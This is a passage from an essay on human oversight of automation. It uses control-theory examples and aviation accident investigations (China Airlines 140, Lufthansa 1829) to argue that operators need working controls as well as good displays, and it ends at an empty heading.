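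Suppose x₁ is zero and x₂ is 0.1. Holding the lever at about −0.40 for half a second, then at about +0.24 for another half-second, brings both variables back to zero. An operator who knew x₂ could calculate those settings. But if x₂ had started at −0.1, the gauge would read the same at every moment, and the same settings would leave x₂ at about −0.54, farther from zero than the −0.27 it would have reached if the operator had done nothing.

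The navigator in the four-way experiment who has a working course control but can't see the system's plan is in this position. The control is strong enough to either fix the problem or double it.

### Limited force and late action

Kalman's definition of controllability allows inputs of any size and any finite amount of time. Operators have limited force and time, so they can lose control of a system that passes the rank tests for both observability and controllability.

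The simplest example has one state variable, dx/dt = x + u, with a gauge that shows x directly and a lever that sets u. Both ranks are 1, as one variable requires. Now limit the lever to settings between −1 and 1. If x is above 1, it keeps growing even with the lever at −1, because its rate of change, x − 1, is still positive. If x is exactly 1, that setting holds it steady but cannot reduce it. If x is positive but below 1, the lever can still bring it back to 0.

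Suppose a disturbance pushes x from zero to 0.2. Without correction, x follows 0.2eᵗ, which reaches 1 after ln 5 ≈ 1.6 seconds. The operator sees the disturbance at once, but needs time to understand it, decide what to do and move the lever.

| Operator applies full opposite effort after | Value of x by then | Further time to return to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.33 | 0.4 seconds |
| 1.0 second | 0.54 | 0.8 seconds |
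| 1.5 seconds | 0.90 | 2.3 seconds |
| 2.0 seconds | 1.48 | Never |

The operator who acts after two seconds has a perfect reading the whole time. In van de Merwe and colleagues' study of navigators, participants took longer to understand the system's decision when the display included its reasoning. In the operator's case, the system recovers slowly with a delay of 1.5 seconds, but if an explanation increases the delay to 2.0 seconds, it never recovers.

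The same calculation shows when a better display does help. If the lever can push with a force of at most M and the disturbance starts at x₀, the operator has ln(M/x₀) seconds to act. Doubling M adds about 0.7 seconds, and so does a display that lets the operator catch a growing disturbance at 0.1 instead of 0.2. Within limits, more force and earlier warning are therefore interchangeable. But if M is 0.1 and a disturbance of 0.2 arrives all at once, the operator has lost control before the gauge moves, and no display can help. M was too small for one Boeing 737 MAX crew, who could not turn the trim wheel by hand. Whether an operator has enough force and time in practice depends on conditions that these equations take as given, including whether the operator can reach the lever.

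Delay also causes trouble in systems where errors do not grow on their own. Suppose the level in a tank has been 1 centimetre too high for a while, and once a minute the operator adds or removes enough to correct the full error shown on a gauge that is a minute behind. The error then goes 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and repeats indefinitely, because the operator keeps correcting the error from a minute earlier. If the operator corrects only a quarter of the reading each time, the error goes 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.31, 0.19 and the level settles.

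Bainbridge wrote that operators who take over from automation may have to wait for feedback before they know what their action did. When the feedback looks wrong, they find it hard to tell whether something is wrong with the plant or they misjudged their own correction. They must then counteract their earlier actions, which adds to their workload. Operators also usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need to take unusual actions when they are out of practice.

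### Operator, automation and plant

The lever in these examples acts directly on the process, but in an automated system the automation sits between them. In *Designing Effective Human-Automation-Plant Interfaces*, Jamieson and Vicente (2005) used control theory to keep the human, the automation and the plant distinct. Their framework sets out conceptual distinctions that they want researchers and designers to respect. They showed that existing automation interfaces in some nuclear plants did not reflect these distinctions, though this finding concerns the design of the interfaces and does not measure how well crews performed with them. They also compared the framework with others' published design guidelines, concluded that the literature often overlooked what the framework revealed, and proposed new guidelines.

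A small change to the last system shows why such distinctions matter. Let the plant again be dx/dt = x + u, without the limit on u, but let the automation set u by the rule u = −3x + gr, where r is the operator's command and g is its weight. Substitution gives dx/dt = −2x + gr. If g is 2, x settles at whatever value the operator commands, but if g is 0, x settles at zero regardless of the command.

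In both cases, the automation has the same power over the plant, and a display could show x, u and r equally well. Whether "the system" is controllable therefore depends on who is controlling it. Limits on commands also matter. If g is 2 but the panel accepts only commands between −0.1 and 0.1, the operator can move x only as far as those commands allow, like the librarian with buttons that shift the target by one degree.

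The distinction also helps explain modes. In *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (2010), O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues at Brookhaven National Laboratory and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission follow Jamieson and Vicente in defining modes by how the automation responds to its inputs.

Changing the mode can change B, the matrix that describes how inputs affect the system. In the hypothetical library, pressing the plus button in NIGHT mode has no effect on that evening's heating. A librarian who overlooks the mode is choosing an input that would work with a different B.

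O'Hara and colleagues want displays to help operators determine whether a failure is in the automation or in the equipment connected to it. If a room is at 14 °C and its target is 16 °C, the controller could have stopped calling for heat or a valve could be stuck. Operators can't tell which from the room temperature alone, but they could if the display also showed the controller's command to the valve. If the command is "open" and the room is cold, the fault is probably in the heating equipment.

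The guidance covers automation displays separately from interaction and control. One of its general principles is that staff should usually be able to redirect automation, stop it and take over. It allows exceptions for actions that people could not reliably perform in time, such as an automatic reactor shutdown. The table of delays gives a reason for these exceptions.

Amelink's doctoral thesis at Delft, *Ecological Automation Design, Extending Work Domain Analysis* (2010), draws a similar triangle whose sides are the interfaces between automation and the work, between operator and automation, and between operator and work. Amelink observes that engineers often design the automation as a purely technical matter and bring in psychologists later to provide a good interface for people. By then, A and B are probably hard to change, but the psychologists can still work on C. This may be one reason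 better displays are a more common remedy than better controls.

Amelink also points out that the border between automation and work is partly a choice. A car's computer-controlled fuel injection is automation, but someone designing a system to drive the car can sensibly count the fuel injection as part of the car.

### Where people differ from the model

Mathematical observability concerns what someone could infer from the readings, but people often infer much less. Vinod and colleagues treat situation awareness as a kind of observability. They explicitly assume that a user who has it can reconstruct the displayed values, their rates of change and combinations of these, and that someone will present the information in a form that suits people.

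In one example, a robot moves along a line and must stay above a minimum speed. Under the analysis's assumptions, displaying its position is enough, since speed is the rate at which position changes. Displaying its acceleration is not enough, because the user would not know its starting speed. But these assumptions leave out the mental effort of working out a rate, which the tank operator described by Hutchins and colleagues had to do while watching a level gauge. A user watching the two-variable gauge would be unlikely to calculate (y + dy/dt − u)/2 mentally while x₂ was growing.

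Vinod and colleagues add constraints that Kalman's test lacks. They look for the smallest set of readings that supports the task, because too much information overwhelms people, and they require more readings when the user trusts the automation less. For control, however, they assume that the automation correctly follows the course the user sets, so their method can choose what to display but does not check whether the user's commands work.

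An operator also needs to know u, and automation may hide it. If x₁ is 1, x₂ is 0.1, and the automation applies an input of −0.2 without showing it, the gauge that reads x₁ + x₂ shows 1.1 and now falls by 1.1 per second. An operator who believes the lever is at zero would calculate that x₂ is zero and conclude that nothing is growing. The China Airlines autopilot that Norman described similarly made corrections without showing them.

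A person may see a reading without understanding what it means. Amelink opens with the Dutch Safety Board's account of a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 that crashed near Amsterdam in 2009. A radio altimeter had failed and affected the autothrottle, which controls engine power. The only indication that the autothrottle was in the wrong mode was the word "RETARD" on the primary flight displays. The board concluded that the crew, with the knowledge they had, could not have understood what the indications meant. To infer the system's state from its outputs, as observability allows, they would have needed to know how the altimeter and the autothrottle were connected, which is part of A in the equations.

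People are not linear controllers. They may ignore a small deviation and react abruptly to a slightly larger one, and they tire and learn, so no fixed matrix describes them for long. For linear systems, engineers can separately design the part that estimates the state and the part that acts on it, and the combination will be stable if each part is. That guarantee does not extend to nonlinear systems in general. Observing and controlling a nonlinear system are still separate properties, but a designer cannot assume that improving one will leave the other undisturbed.

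*Striving for safety* (Flach, Carroll and colleagues, 2015) shows how observation and control become entangled in organisations. Workers at the Millstone nuclear power station could see maintenance backlogs growing under pressure to cut costs, but had little direct control over the priorities that worried them. The regulator was receiving about 50 allegations a year from employees. When new management later disciplined the head of the oversight department over long-standing problems, many employees took it as an attack on independent oversight. Flach and colleagues argue that almost every decision in an organisation is also a communication, whereas in Kalman's equations a control input never changes how measurements relate to the system's state.

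Their other case, floor cleaning in fast-food restaurants, has the opposite gap. Managers are responsible for training staff to mop the floors but are generally absent during the night shift, when much of the mopping happens. Many restaurants used enzyme cleaners that hot water deactivates, and 62% of the employees who worked with these cleaners reported using warm or hot water. The researchers who collected these figures recommended, among other measures, a dispenser that supplies only cold water, which would correct the mistake without a manager having to see it.

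People can also find inputs that the designer did not include in B. A navigator who cannot turn the ship may still be able to radio the other vessel. The librarian has no button but can telephone the contractor, and if the contractor answers and the radiators have three hours to heat the reading room, it will be warm by closing time.

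## What an operator needs besides a display

The librarian can see from the panel that the room is cold and that the heating is in NIGHT, but still has to find someone who can change the schedule. To correct a mistake by the automation, an operator has to notice it, understand it, know an action that would correct it, and be able to reach the control. The automation then has to let the operator override it, and the action has to be strong enough and come in time. Arguments for visible automation often rest on the assumption that operators who can see a mistake will correct it.

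Suppose a self-steering car on a motorway starts to follow an old lane marking towards a barrier. Any one of seven failures is then enough to cause a crash.

| What has to be true | How it can fail on its own | What a display can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| The driver notices the error | The driver is looking in the mirror | Sound an alarm |
| The driver understands it | The driver feels the wheel move and blames the wind | Show that the car is following the old marking |
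| The driver knows an action that works | The driver presses "cancel", which turns off the cruise control but not the steering | Name the right control |
| The driver can reach the control and may use it | The steering switch is in a menu that locks while the car is moving | Nothing |
| The automation yields | The driver turns the wheel and a motor turns it back | Show that the motor is resisting |
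| The action is strong enough | The car accepts corrections of two degrees and needs five | Show the limit |
| The action comes in time | The driver turns the wheel fully, but half a second late | Warn earlier, or waste time with a long explanation |

A display can greatly help the driver notice and understand what is happening, and the driver can learn the right action from it. It can show a resisting motor or a two-degree limit, but it can't remove either. The locked menu makes the steering inaccessible, while the motor, the limit and the late response each make it uncontrollable.

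Some of these steps matter less when one action works against many faults. A driver who sees the barrier and brakes hard doesn't need to know about the lane marking. The best argument for a big stop button is that it spares the operator most of the diagnosis. The list also assumes that the operator will act, but the first officer in Norman's Cape Cod example did not.

Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, similarly divides pilots' errors into two kinds. Pilots make monitoring errors when they fail to detect that the aircraft is deviating from what they wanted, and intervening errors when they can't correct the deviation or don't understand why it happened or what to do about it.

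### From noticing to knowing what to do

The best evidence on the early steps comes from *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993), which reports three studies of the flight management system in the Boeing 737-300. This computer stores the planned route and can fly the aircraft along it. Pilots program it with a keyboard and screen, or use a separate panel of knobs and buttons to give it simpler targets, such as a heading or an altitude. The system has many modes and sometimes changes mode by itself.

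Earl Wiener had found that about 55% of pilots with more than a year on the Boeing 757 were still surprised by its automation. To find out what the surprises were, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Most often, the system stopped holding a chosen vertical speed in order to protect the airspeed, and the aircraft could then climb or descend at a very different rate. Another 38 concerned the calculations behind automatic descents, which pilots found hard to picture.

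Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the aircraft, over 15 simulator sessions. The crews soon learned recipes for standard tasks. Late in their training, many still had trouble handling unusual situations, including getting out of a mode.

In the third study, 20 airline pilots each flew a simulated hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had considerable airline experience on the 737-300, and six were about to finish training on it. An instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control, and an observer introduced faults and recorded what the pilots did. The pilots also answered questions during quiet parts of the flight.

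To test whether pilots would notice a change, Sarter and Woods simulated the loss of the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway, at about 3,000 feet on the final approach. The glideslope indicator and the guidance bars disappeared from the display the pilots were looking at. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although Sarter and Woods did not time them precisely. People easily miss a symbol that has gone, so removing one is a poor way to show a fault. Olson describes another simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page they needed to detect an error still missed it among similar-looking numbers. A better display could help with both problems.

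The 20 pilots were asked how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots, to test their understanding of the autothrottle. During takeoff, the autothrottle pushes the throttles forward until the aircraft reaches 64 knots, after which the pilot can move them freely. If a pilot pulls them back at 40 knots without disconnecting the autothrottle, they advance again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots did not mention disconnecting it. Three of the 16 realised their mistake when asked about it directly, and two others were unsure but said they would hold the throttles back by hand. Of the four who answered correctly at once, one thought disconnecting the autothrottle was simply standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise.

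Sarter and Woods also asked the pilots how they would get out of approach mode, in which the aircraft follows radio beams to the runway, if air traffic control told them to change heading and altitude. Once the aircraft has captured both beams, a pilot can leave the mode only by pressing the go-around buttons on the throttles, turning off the autopilot and both flight directors (which generate the guidance bars), or retuning a radio. Three pilots knew all three methods, and seven knew none. Fourteen suggested at least one method that would have failed, including six who thought they could cancel the mode by pressing the approach button again. In a near-collision, a pilot would not have time to try several methods.

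These proportions do not show how often airline crews make such mistakes. Sarter and Woods designed the flight around known difficulties, tested only 20 volunteers on one type of aircraft, and sometimes asked pilots what they would do instead of having them do it. The 14 experienced pilots had spent an average of about 1,000 hours in cockpits of this kind, so inexperience does not explain the results. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can fly for years using a few familiar methods without meeting a situation that would expose the gaps in their knowledge.

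A display could reduce that gap by listing the actions that work in the current mode. For example, "To leave approach mode, press GO-AROUND" would have helped the seven pilots who didn't know how to leave it. According to *Five Common Design Errors and How to Avoid Them* (Sherry, Polson and Feary, 2001), efficient and robust use of cockpit automation depends on how many sequences of actions pilots have to memorise. Putting the sequence on the screen narrows the gulf of execution only if the system has an effective command to list, and the library's panel has none.

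### Automation surprises

Woods and Sarter (1997), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, use the term "automation surprise" for cases in which automation does something its operator did not expect or fails to do something the operator expected. They trace these surprises to a lack of mode awareness, meaning that the pilot has lost track of what the automation is doing or will do next. Sarter and Woods (2000) argue that the problem does not lie only with the pilot. An operator may know how each mode works and still be surprised if the system changes mode without making the change obvious.

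Some surprises come from commands that operators only think they have given. In the 1993 experiment, five of the six pilots in training and two of the 14 experienced ones at least once entered new targets without activating a mode that would act on them, and were surprised when the aircraft did not respond. Sarter and Woods compare this to talking to a colleague, who would take a new altitude as an instruction to fly there, whereas the flight management system needed a separate command.

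A surprise is easy to correct if there is plenty of time. Sarter and Woods also discuss the crash of an airliner at Bangalore, in which the pilot had selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was levelling off. The selection unexpectedly put the automation into a descent mode with the engines at idle. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, which was too late to recover, and a fuller explanation would not have given them more time.

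### Directability

In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) say that designers should build in observability and directability from the beginning. They use "observability" loosely to mean that users can see what automated agents are doing and what they will do next in relation to the process. Directability means that users can redirect the agents fluently when they see a need to intervene. They argue that many systems perform adequately only because resourceful people make up for uncommunicative and uncooperative machines.

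"Fluently" requires more than a command for each function that the operator can reach. In the 737-300, a pilot can leave approach mode by retuning a radio, but a pilot who needs to turn away from another aircraft is unlikely to think of the radio. A designer who checks only whether each function has a command would miss this problem.

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) adds predictability and applies the scheme to robots that work with people. Observability means that each party makes relevant parts of its status and knowledge available to the other in a form the other can interpret. Predictability means that each party's actions are regular enough for the other to plan around them. Christoffersen and Woods include the automation's next action in observability, but treating it separately makes sense because people can predict some machines without any display. Someone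 who has used a lift a few times knows that it will stop at the floor they chose.

Directability covers explicit commands, such as assigning a task, as well as suggestions and warnings that influence what the other party does. It works in both directions, so a robot that warns its operator about an obstacle is directing the operator. This definition is broader than the operator's ability to redirect automation while it is running, and a robot that ignored every command could still meet part of it by giving warnings.

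Johnson and colleagues use the example of a blind person and a guide dog to explain why delegation creates a need for direction. The dog helps the person find a safe path, but the person now needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, a ship with a navigator at the helm needs no command for telling a steering system to pass behind another vessel until the owner installs such a system.

One recommended method is for designers to list the tasks in a joint activity and record who can perform each task and who can support the performer. They then provide enough observability, predictability and directability for each useful form of support to work, rather than as much as possible. For instance, if a person could help a robot recognise a mug, the robot has to show the person its camera image and accept the person's answer. If it only shows the image, the person can see what is wrong but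 cannot help.

Johnson and colleagues find all three concerns in a field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, in which scientists worked with a robot in a desert. The scientists could not watch the robot carry out their commands and did not always understand its decisions. In some situations, only the robot could act, and the scientists had no authority over it. Johnson and colleagues suggest that better directability would have helped, although the field study did not test this. They illustrate their own method with results from the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition between 26 teams. Such a contest can show that a whole design works, but not how much directability contributed to its success.

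### Stopping, vetoing, adjusting and redirecting

An operator may have one kind of control over automation and lack others. Suppose a collision-avoidance system is about to turn a ship across the bow of another vessel.

| Kind of control | The navigator's command | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | "Stop steering" | The ship keeps moving and the navigator has to steer |
| Vetoing | "Don't make that turn" | The system keeps running without making the turn |
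| Adjusting | "Pass at one mile, not half a mile" | The system makes the same manoeuvre with more room |
| Redirecting | "Pass behind the other ship" | The system makes a different manoeuvre |

With only a stop button, the navigator can prevent the turn before it begins, but pressing the button also switches off everything else the system was doing. The navigator can then steer behind the other ship by hand, achieving the same outcome as redirecting the system, if they have the skill and time and the ship responds to the helm. Bainbridge pointed out that automation tends to erode that skill.

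One crew in Sarter and Woods's survey could not redirect their automation. Their aircraft was in approach mode and following both beams when air traffic control told them to hold their altitude and turn 90 degrees to the left. They selected altitude hold and then a heading, but the automation accepted neither, so they eventually turned off all the automatic flight systems. The crew knew what they wanted and could reach the buttons, but that was not enough to change what the automation was doing. Switching it off helped only because they could fly the turn themselves.

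Operators cannot always take over manually. Olson's example is a Category III landing, a type of automatic landing for very poor visibility. It requires performance beyond what a human pilot can provide, so a pilot who spots a problem can't land by hand and has to give the automation further instructions. If the pilot had only a stop button, pressing it would leave nothing able to complete the landing.

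Sometimes the operator needs a way to keep the machine going. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) discuss "phantom braking", in which a partly automated car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there. The designers expect the driver to intervene when the automation goes wrong, but van Paassen and colleagues write that the driver has no quick way to override the braking. An emergency stop would make the problem worse, so the driver needs a way to veto the braking.

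An operator usually has limited time to veto an automated action. Johnson and colleagues describe Fong's "collaborative control", in which a robot asks a person questions such as "Can I drive through?" If the person does not answer soon enough, the robot decides for itself. This lets the robot use human judgment without waiting indefinitely, but a person who is too busy to answer has no say in the decision. To make silence count as a refusal, a designer would have to make the robot wait.

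Van Paassen and colleagues judge whether people have meaningful control by asking whether they have a real possibility of controlling the outcome and achieving their goals. This is a better test than whether the interface has an override. The crew that switched off their autopilot had meaningful control by this test, but a driver who can't cancel phantom braking does not. Van Paassen and colleagues do not demand manual control everywhere.

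### What happens when the steps are multiplied

If every step has to succeed, the chance that an operator corrects an error is the product of the chances for each step. The numbers below are invented, and each is the chance of success given that the previous steps succeeded. An operator notices an error half the time. Having noticed it, the operator chooses the right action with probability 0.8, which covers both understanding the error and knowing what to do. The automation yields to that action with probability 0.25, which covers being able to reach the control and having enough force. If it yields, the correction comes in time with probability 0.8. The chance of a successful correction is then:

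0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.08

The operator corrects 8 errors out of 100. Now suppose the designers install an excellent display that raises the chance of noticing to 0.95:

0.95 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.152

This nearly doubles the number of corrections, to about 15 in 100. If the designers instead leave the display alone and raise the chance that the automation yields to 0.9, the result is:

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.288

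The operator now corrects about 29 of every 100 errors, although half of all errors still go unnoticed. With both changes, the operator corrects about 55.

The second change helps more because the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Raising the chance that the operator notices the error from 0.5 to 0.95 multiplies the result by 1.9, while raising the chance that the automation yields from 0.25 to 0.9 multiplies it by 3.6. Even if a perfect display ensured that the operator always noticed the error, chose the right action and acted in time, the result could not exceed 0.25 if the automation still yielded only a quarter of the time.

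With different numbers, improving the display would help more. Suppose the automation already yields with probability 0.9, but the operator notices only 30% of errors. The overall probability of success is then about 0.17. Making the automation yield every time raises it only to 0.19, while raising the chance of noticing to 0.95 brings it to 0.55. Designers therefore need to know which step fails most often before they choose a remedy. Sarter and Woods's studies help because they tested separate steps, such as whether pilots noticed a lost signal and whether they knew how to leave a mode.

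The steps can also affect each other. Suppose the new display raises the chance of noticing to 0.95 but takes so long to read that the chance of acting in time falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The result is about 0.11 instead of 0.152, so the display loses more than half of its benefit.

The calculation counts only errors that the operator ought to correct. Automation that yields more readily will also yield when the operator is wrong, so a designer would have to subtract the harm caused by mistaken interventions.

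### Seeing a flaw now and fixing it later

One could object that visibility is already an indirect form of control. People who can see that a system behaves badly can refuse to use it, retrain it if it learns from data, or persuade its makers to redesign it. They can't do any of this if the flaw is hidden. The librarian who sees that NIGHT begins too early can ask the contractor to change the schedule so that the room is warm next Thursday.

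The objection is right about the long run. Van Paassen and colleagues argue that today's automation does not reason about whether its actions still serve its designers' goals. The operator must do that reasoning at the time, or the designers must do it in advance and revise the system later through slower changes, much like software updates. Boeing's revision of the 737 MAX's flight-control software, which they describe, was one such update. It changed when the software would act on future flights but could not help the crews who had already encountered the original version.

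Indirect control also takes several steps, in which someone reports the flaw, the maker accepts the report and finds a remedy, and the new version reaches the people who use the system. If a flaw appears once a week and the remedy takes six months, operators will face it about 26 more times. That may be acceptable if the result is a cold reading room, but not if each occurrence could kill someone. The operators who face the flaw in the meantime are often not the people who decide when to fix it.

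Redesign can also cause problems while several versions of a system are in use at once. During Sarter and Woods's survey, the airline was using three slightly different versions of the flight management software. Pilots reported difficulty entering data 54 times, often because a format that one version accepted was invalid in another. The message "Invalid Entry" showed that the system had rejected their command, but not what it would accept.

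Sometimes an indirect route is fast enough to work during the event, as the librarian's telephone call to the contractor may be. Software is a favourable case for the objection, because engineers can sometimes change a program while it is failing. Even there, people usually have to act directly. People had to intervene to resolve 75% of the 189 incidents involving automation examined in the VOID, a collection of software incident reports. The collection probably overstates the need for intervention, because people are unlikely to report a fault that the automation fixed by itself. But in the incidents where people did intervene, seeing the fault was useful because the engineers also had commands that could change the system that day.

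## Accidents in which crews saw the problem and could not redirect the automation

A crew close to the ground or to another ship may have only a minute or two to correct an error, while engineers with a failing program can often try one command after another and watch the results. The official investigations of accidents involving two airliners and a warship recorded what the crews saw and which controls they tried. These records help show which step failed between noticing the error and correcting it. All three accidents are more complicated than the case of the cold library, where the librarian had an accurate display but no button.

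### China Airlines 140

On 26 April 1994, an Airbus A300-600R from Taipei was approaching Nagoya, Japan. The first officer was flying by hand and the captain was monitoring. At about 1,070 feet, the first officer accidentally tripped the "go lever", which selects go-around mode. In this mode, the automation abandons the landing by adding thrust and climbing. The lever sits below the thrust lever knobs and moves in the same direction as a hand closing around them.

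The crew still wanted to land. The timeline below comes from the official Japanese investigation, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996).

| Seconds after the lever tripped | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5–7 | The captain tells the first officer that he has triggered the go lever, and to disengage "it" |
| 13 | One of the pilots engages both autopilots, which start in go-around mode |
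| 15 | The autopilots begin to move the stabiliser nose-up while the first officer pushes the column forward |
| 18 | The captain orders him to push down |
| 25 | The captain points out that the aircraft is in go-around mode |
| 32 | The stabiliser gets close to its nose-up limit |
| 40 | The captain points out the mode again |
| 44–46 | The first officer disconnects the autopilots and reports that he still cannot push the nose down |
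| 52 | An automatic stall protection adds thrust |
| 58 | The captain takes over and pushes the column fully forward |
| 66 | The captain gives up the landing and adds thrust |
| 81 | The nose is 53 degrees up and the aircraft has stalled |
| 100 | The aircraft hits the ground near the runway |

The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board.

The captain mentioned the lever or the mode three times in 35 seconds, so he had clearly read the mode display. But to leave go-around mode, the crew had to select both a new lateral mode, which governs heading, and a new vertical mode other than LAND. Pressing the LAND button alone had no effect. The commission inferred that the crew had done only that, because the flight recorder showed no change of mode and the captain later asked about land mode. The manual would have misled anyone who consulted it, because it implied that selecting a new vertical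 mode was enough. Doing so removed the words GO AROUND from the display but left part of the function active.

The column moved only the elevators, which are hinged panels along the rear edge of the horizontal stabiliser. On this aircraft the whole stabiliser also pivots, and the autopilot kept control of it even when a pilot pushed hard enough to move the elevators against the autopilot. As the first officer pushed the elevators nose-down, the autopilot turned the stabiliser nose-up to return to the planned climb. The stabiliser has about three times the area of the elevators, and its effect eventually exceeded theirs. The first officer also seems to have pressed the trim switch three times, probably to relieve the force on the column. That switch normally moves the stabiliser, but it does nothing while an autopilot is on.

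The crew could therefore reach the mode panel, the column and the trim switch, but none of them changed the automation's behaviour as the crew intended. The column was the most dangerous of the three because it partly worked. The aircraft did descend for about half a minute, which must have made pushing seem right. If the first officer had let go early on, the autopilots would probably have flown an ordinary go-around, and the crew could have tried the landing again.

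A clearer mode display would have changed little, since the captain was already reading the mode aloud. A display that listed the selections needed to leave the mode might have helped. But the crew also lacked more important information, the position of the stabiliser. Two indicators and two turning wheels showed it, but they were on the pedestal between the seats, outside the pilots' normal view, in a dark cockpit. In the fuel leak case Norman described, the crew had missed a control wheel turning right in front of them.

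Airbus originally designed a sound to warn pilots whenever the stabiliser kept moving. The British regulator asked for the warning to sound less often during automatic landings, and Airbus responded by removing it whenever an autopilot was in command. The commission believed that the sound would have led the crew to recognise the change or suspect the automation.

The sound might well have saved the aircraft, because once the first officer disconnected the autopilots, the crew could again move the stabiliser with the trim switch. The autopilots had turned the stabiliser by seven degrees in about 18 seconds, and it stayed where they had left it. If the switch worked at a similar rate, a pilot who held it down from the moment of disconnection could have reversed the whole movement in about 18 seconds. The stall came about 36 seconds after disconnection. The captain used the switch only intermittently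 because, according to the commission, he did not know how far out of position the stabiliser was. The stall protection shortened the time he had by adding thrust, which raised the nose further with the stabiliser in that position.

The Nagoya crew therefore had visibility without control for about half a minute, while the autopilots were on. After that, they had a control but did not know they needed it.

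After an incident in 1985, Airbus designed a change that made the autopilot disconnect when a pilot applied more than 15 kilograms of force to the column. The aircraft that crashed was built with this change, but the change did not apply in go-around mode or in the last part of an automatic landing. The same push on the column would have disconnected the autopilot in other modes, and the pilots could not tell by feel whether the disconnect was active.

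Two further serious incidents followed, at Helsinki in 1989 and Moscow in 1991, both after a switch to go-around mode. In June 1993, Airbus extended the disconnection to go-around mode above 400 feet, and classed the modification as "Recommended" instead of "Mandatory". China Airlines judged it not urgent and decided to modify each flight control computer the next time it needed repair. None needed repair in the ten months before the accident.

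The commission considered that the modification would have kept the stabiliser from reaching its dangerous position. This seems right, as the first officer was pushing hard well above 400 feet. The modification would also have worked even if neither pilot had noticed the stabiliser, understood the mode or remembered how to leave it. It would not have helped a crew pushing against the autopilot below 400 feet.

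*Causes* (1996), the fourth chapter of the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's report, lists both the missing warning and the missing modification among twelve contributing factors.

### Lufthansa 1829

According to an interim report by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU, 2015), Lufthansa flight 1829, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board, left Bilbao at 07:48 on 5 November 2014. About eight minutes later, as it climbed through very cold air, two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze in position. Nobody was hurt, so the pilots could tell investigators what they had seen.

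These sensors are small vanes that turn with the airflow and measure the angle at which the wings meet the air. If the angle is too steep, the wings stall. The A321's flight-control computers therefore lower the nose when the measured angle passes a threshold, a form of flight-envelope protection. They also compare the readings from the three sensors and discard any that is too far from the average. This catches a single faulty sensor, but here two wrong readings agreed, and the computers eventually discarded the correct one.

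The frozen sensors showed an angle of about 4.5 degrees, which was harmless at first. But the threshold falls as the aircraft flies faster relative to the speed of sound, and near 31,000 feet it had fallen to 4.2 degrees. The captain noticed that the band marking the speeds at which the protection acts was rising unusually fast on the airspeed scale. The co-pilot reduced the rate of climb to let the aircraft accelerate. This would have been sensible if the aircraft had really been close to stalling, but with the sensors frozen, more speed only lowered the threshold further.

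At 08:03:52 the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, and the protection became active at once. It lowered the nose, which would normally reduce the measured angle and end the intervention. But a frozen vane's reading does not change, so the computers kept commanding nose-down. Unlike the autopilot, the protection had no off button within easy reach. The co-pilot pulled his sidestick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft still reached a descent rate of 4,000 feet per minute.

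About 45 seconds after the disconnection, the captain took over and pulled the stick all the way back, which stopped the descent near 27,000 feet. Airbus later warned that in a similar case even full back stick might not be enough, and the figures in the BFU report suggest why. With the protection active, the pilot uses the stick to request an angle of attack instead of a rate of movement. The request can range from the threshold to a maximum, which were 4.2 and 5.8 degrees when the trouble began. At those limits, a pilot can raise the nose by requesting more than the frozen 4.5 degrees. Both limits fall as speed increases, though, and if the maximum drops below 4.5, the computers will lower the nose even with the stick fully back.

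The captain had stopped the dive but did not have normal control. He had to keep the stick more than halfway back, the autopilots would not engage, and the nose-up trim was limited. The crew's handbook had no procedure for this situation. Resetting two of the computers one after the other did not help.

At 08:11, the aircraft automatically sent the readings from all three sensors to Lufthansa's technicians. The crew wrote to them at 08:24, and reported a little later that the fault display was showing a message about sensor 3. The technicians suggested looking up the readings and, if necessary, switching off the air data unit connected to that sensor. The crew tried this at 08:36, but sensor 3 was the one that worked, and nothing changed.

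At 08:52 the technicians wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen, and five minutes later that switching off unit 2 might be enough. The crew switched it off at 08:59. The computers had already rejected unit 3, so they now had too few sources for the protection and switched to "alternate law", a reduced set of control rules without that protection. The captain could then release the stick, the autopilot worked again, and the aircraft landed at 09:49.

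For most of an hour, the crew did not know which switches to use, and the people who could interpret the readings were on the ground, connected to the aircraft by a slow text link. The link was fast enough only because the captain could hold the aircraft level at 27,000 feet in the meantime. The first dive had lost about 4,000 feet, more than the aircraft at Nagoya had below it when its trouble began at 1,070 feet.

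A better display could have shortened that hour considerably. The aircraft had readings from all three sensors, and two of them had not changed through a climb, a dive and a return to level flight. A message that named sensors 1 and 2 as suspect, and the switches that would disable them, would have given the crew in seconds what took the technicians until 08:57. The message they had pointed to the healthy sensor, which was worse than no message. But a better message would have helped only because the crew had switches to disconnect the sensors from the protection. Without them, the captain would have understood the fault but still had to hold the stick back until he landed.

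As an immediate remedy, Airbus sent operators a procedure in December for switching off two of the three air data units. On 9 December, less than five weeks after the flight, the European Aviation Safety Agency required crews to learn of it before their next flight. The procedure supplied what had been missing, knowledge of an action that works, without adding a gauge or a switch. Airbus described it as provisional while it worked on a final solution.

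### USS John S. McCain

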